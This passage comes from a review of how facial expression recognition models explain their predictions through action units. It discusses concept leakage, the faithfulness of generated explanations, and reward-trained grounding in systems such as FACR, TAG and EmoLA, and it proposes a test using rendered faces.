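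One remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before predicting the label, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the lamp example, 0.95 and 0.85 both become 1, which removes the information about the lamp. Rounding usually lowers accuracy if the concepts don't cover everything relevant. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defends some leakage, provided that training also teaches the model to respond correctly when a person supplies the true concepts. This is a good argument for a radiologist who wants to correct a model's mistakes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model used AU12 or the lamp, because the leaked information is still unlabeled.

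### Explanations in words

Huynh and colleagues also attached a small language model to FACR and trained it to name the active units. When they set a unit to 0, its name disappeared from the text only 6 per cent of the time. The language model had mostly learned which units usually occur together and which belong to each emotion.

They then changed the generator so that a unit becomes harder to name the further its number falls below 0.5. With this constraint, removing a listed unit deleted its name from the text 62 per cent of the time. In some of the remaining cases, the text had never named the unit. The constraint ties the words to the numbers in z, but the numbers can still be wrong. One typical explanation lists a dropped jaw, raised lip corners and pressed lips as characteristic of happiness, which is an odd combination for a smile.

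A language model without any of this training did about as well on a similar test. It received the list of units as text, and when the researchers deleted a relevant unit, its predicted emotion changed appropriately in 57 per cent of cases. Consistency with a written list is therefore fairly easy to achieve, and it isn't evidence that a model relies on the face.

*TAG* trains a larger model to write out its reasoning about the photograph, with boxes around parts of the face, before giving an answer. The model is trained first on examples and then by trial and error. One of the rewards is the overlap between its boxes and those of an action unit detector.

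| Stage of training | Accuracy on RAF-DB | Overlap with detected units |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples | 89.02% | 46.7% |
| Then rewards for the right answer and format | 90.22% | 43.5% |
| With the reward for overlap as well | 92.80% | 60.2% |

When only the answer and format earned rewards, accuracy rose while the boxes got worse, so the model didn't need better boxes to improve. The overlap reward improved both, and the boxes also matched the regions found by OpenFace, which wasn't used in training. But the reward compares each box with the nearest active unit, whichever unit the text names, so a box around the mouth earns credit for a smile even if the text describes a wrinkled nose. The model also sees the whole face throughout, so its answer may not depend on the regions in the boxes.

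EmoLA, an earlier model that names emotions and action units, has a similar weakness. Huynh and colleagues ran it on the same Aff-Wild2 frames as FACR. EmoLA found more of the units that were present (52 against 37 per cent), but fewer of the units it named were correct (51 against 59 per cent). These figures measure how accurately EmoLA names units, not whether it relies on them to name emotions, and it has no internal number for each unit that could be set to 0 to test this.

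| System | What training rewards | What remains to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Belharbi and colleagues | Activity in the regions of the expected units | Whether covering those regions changes the output more than before |
| AGCM | Correct action units and heatmaps for each of them | Whether the embeddings carry other information |
| TAG | Boxes that overlap detected units | Whether the answer depends on what is in the boxes |
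| FACR | Outputs that respond to the units in a graph | Whether each unit's number responds to that movement in the face |

The rendered faces that Inagaki and colleagues used could provide a common test. One could raise AU4 alone, in steps, and check that the model's AU4 score rises, that its scores for the other units stay the same, and that the output changes as the explanation implies. Repeating this with different lighting or a different background would show whether the AU4 score responds to those as well as to the brows.
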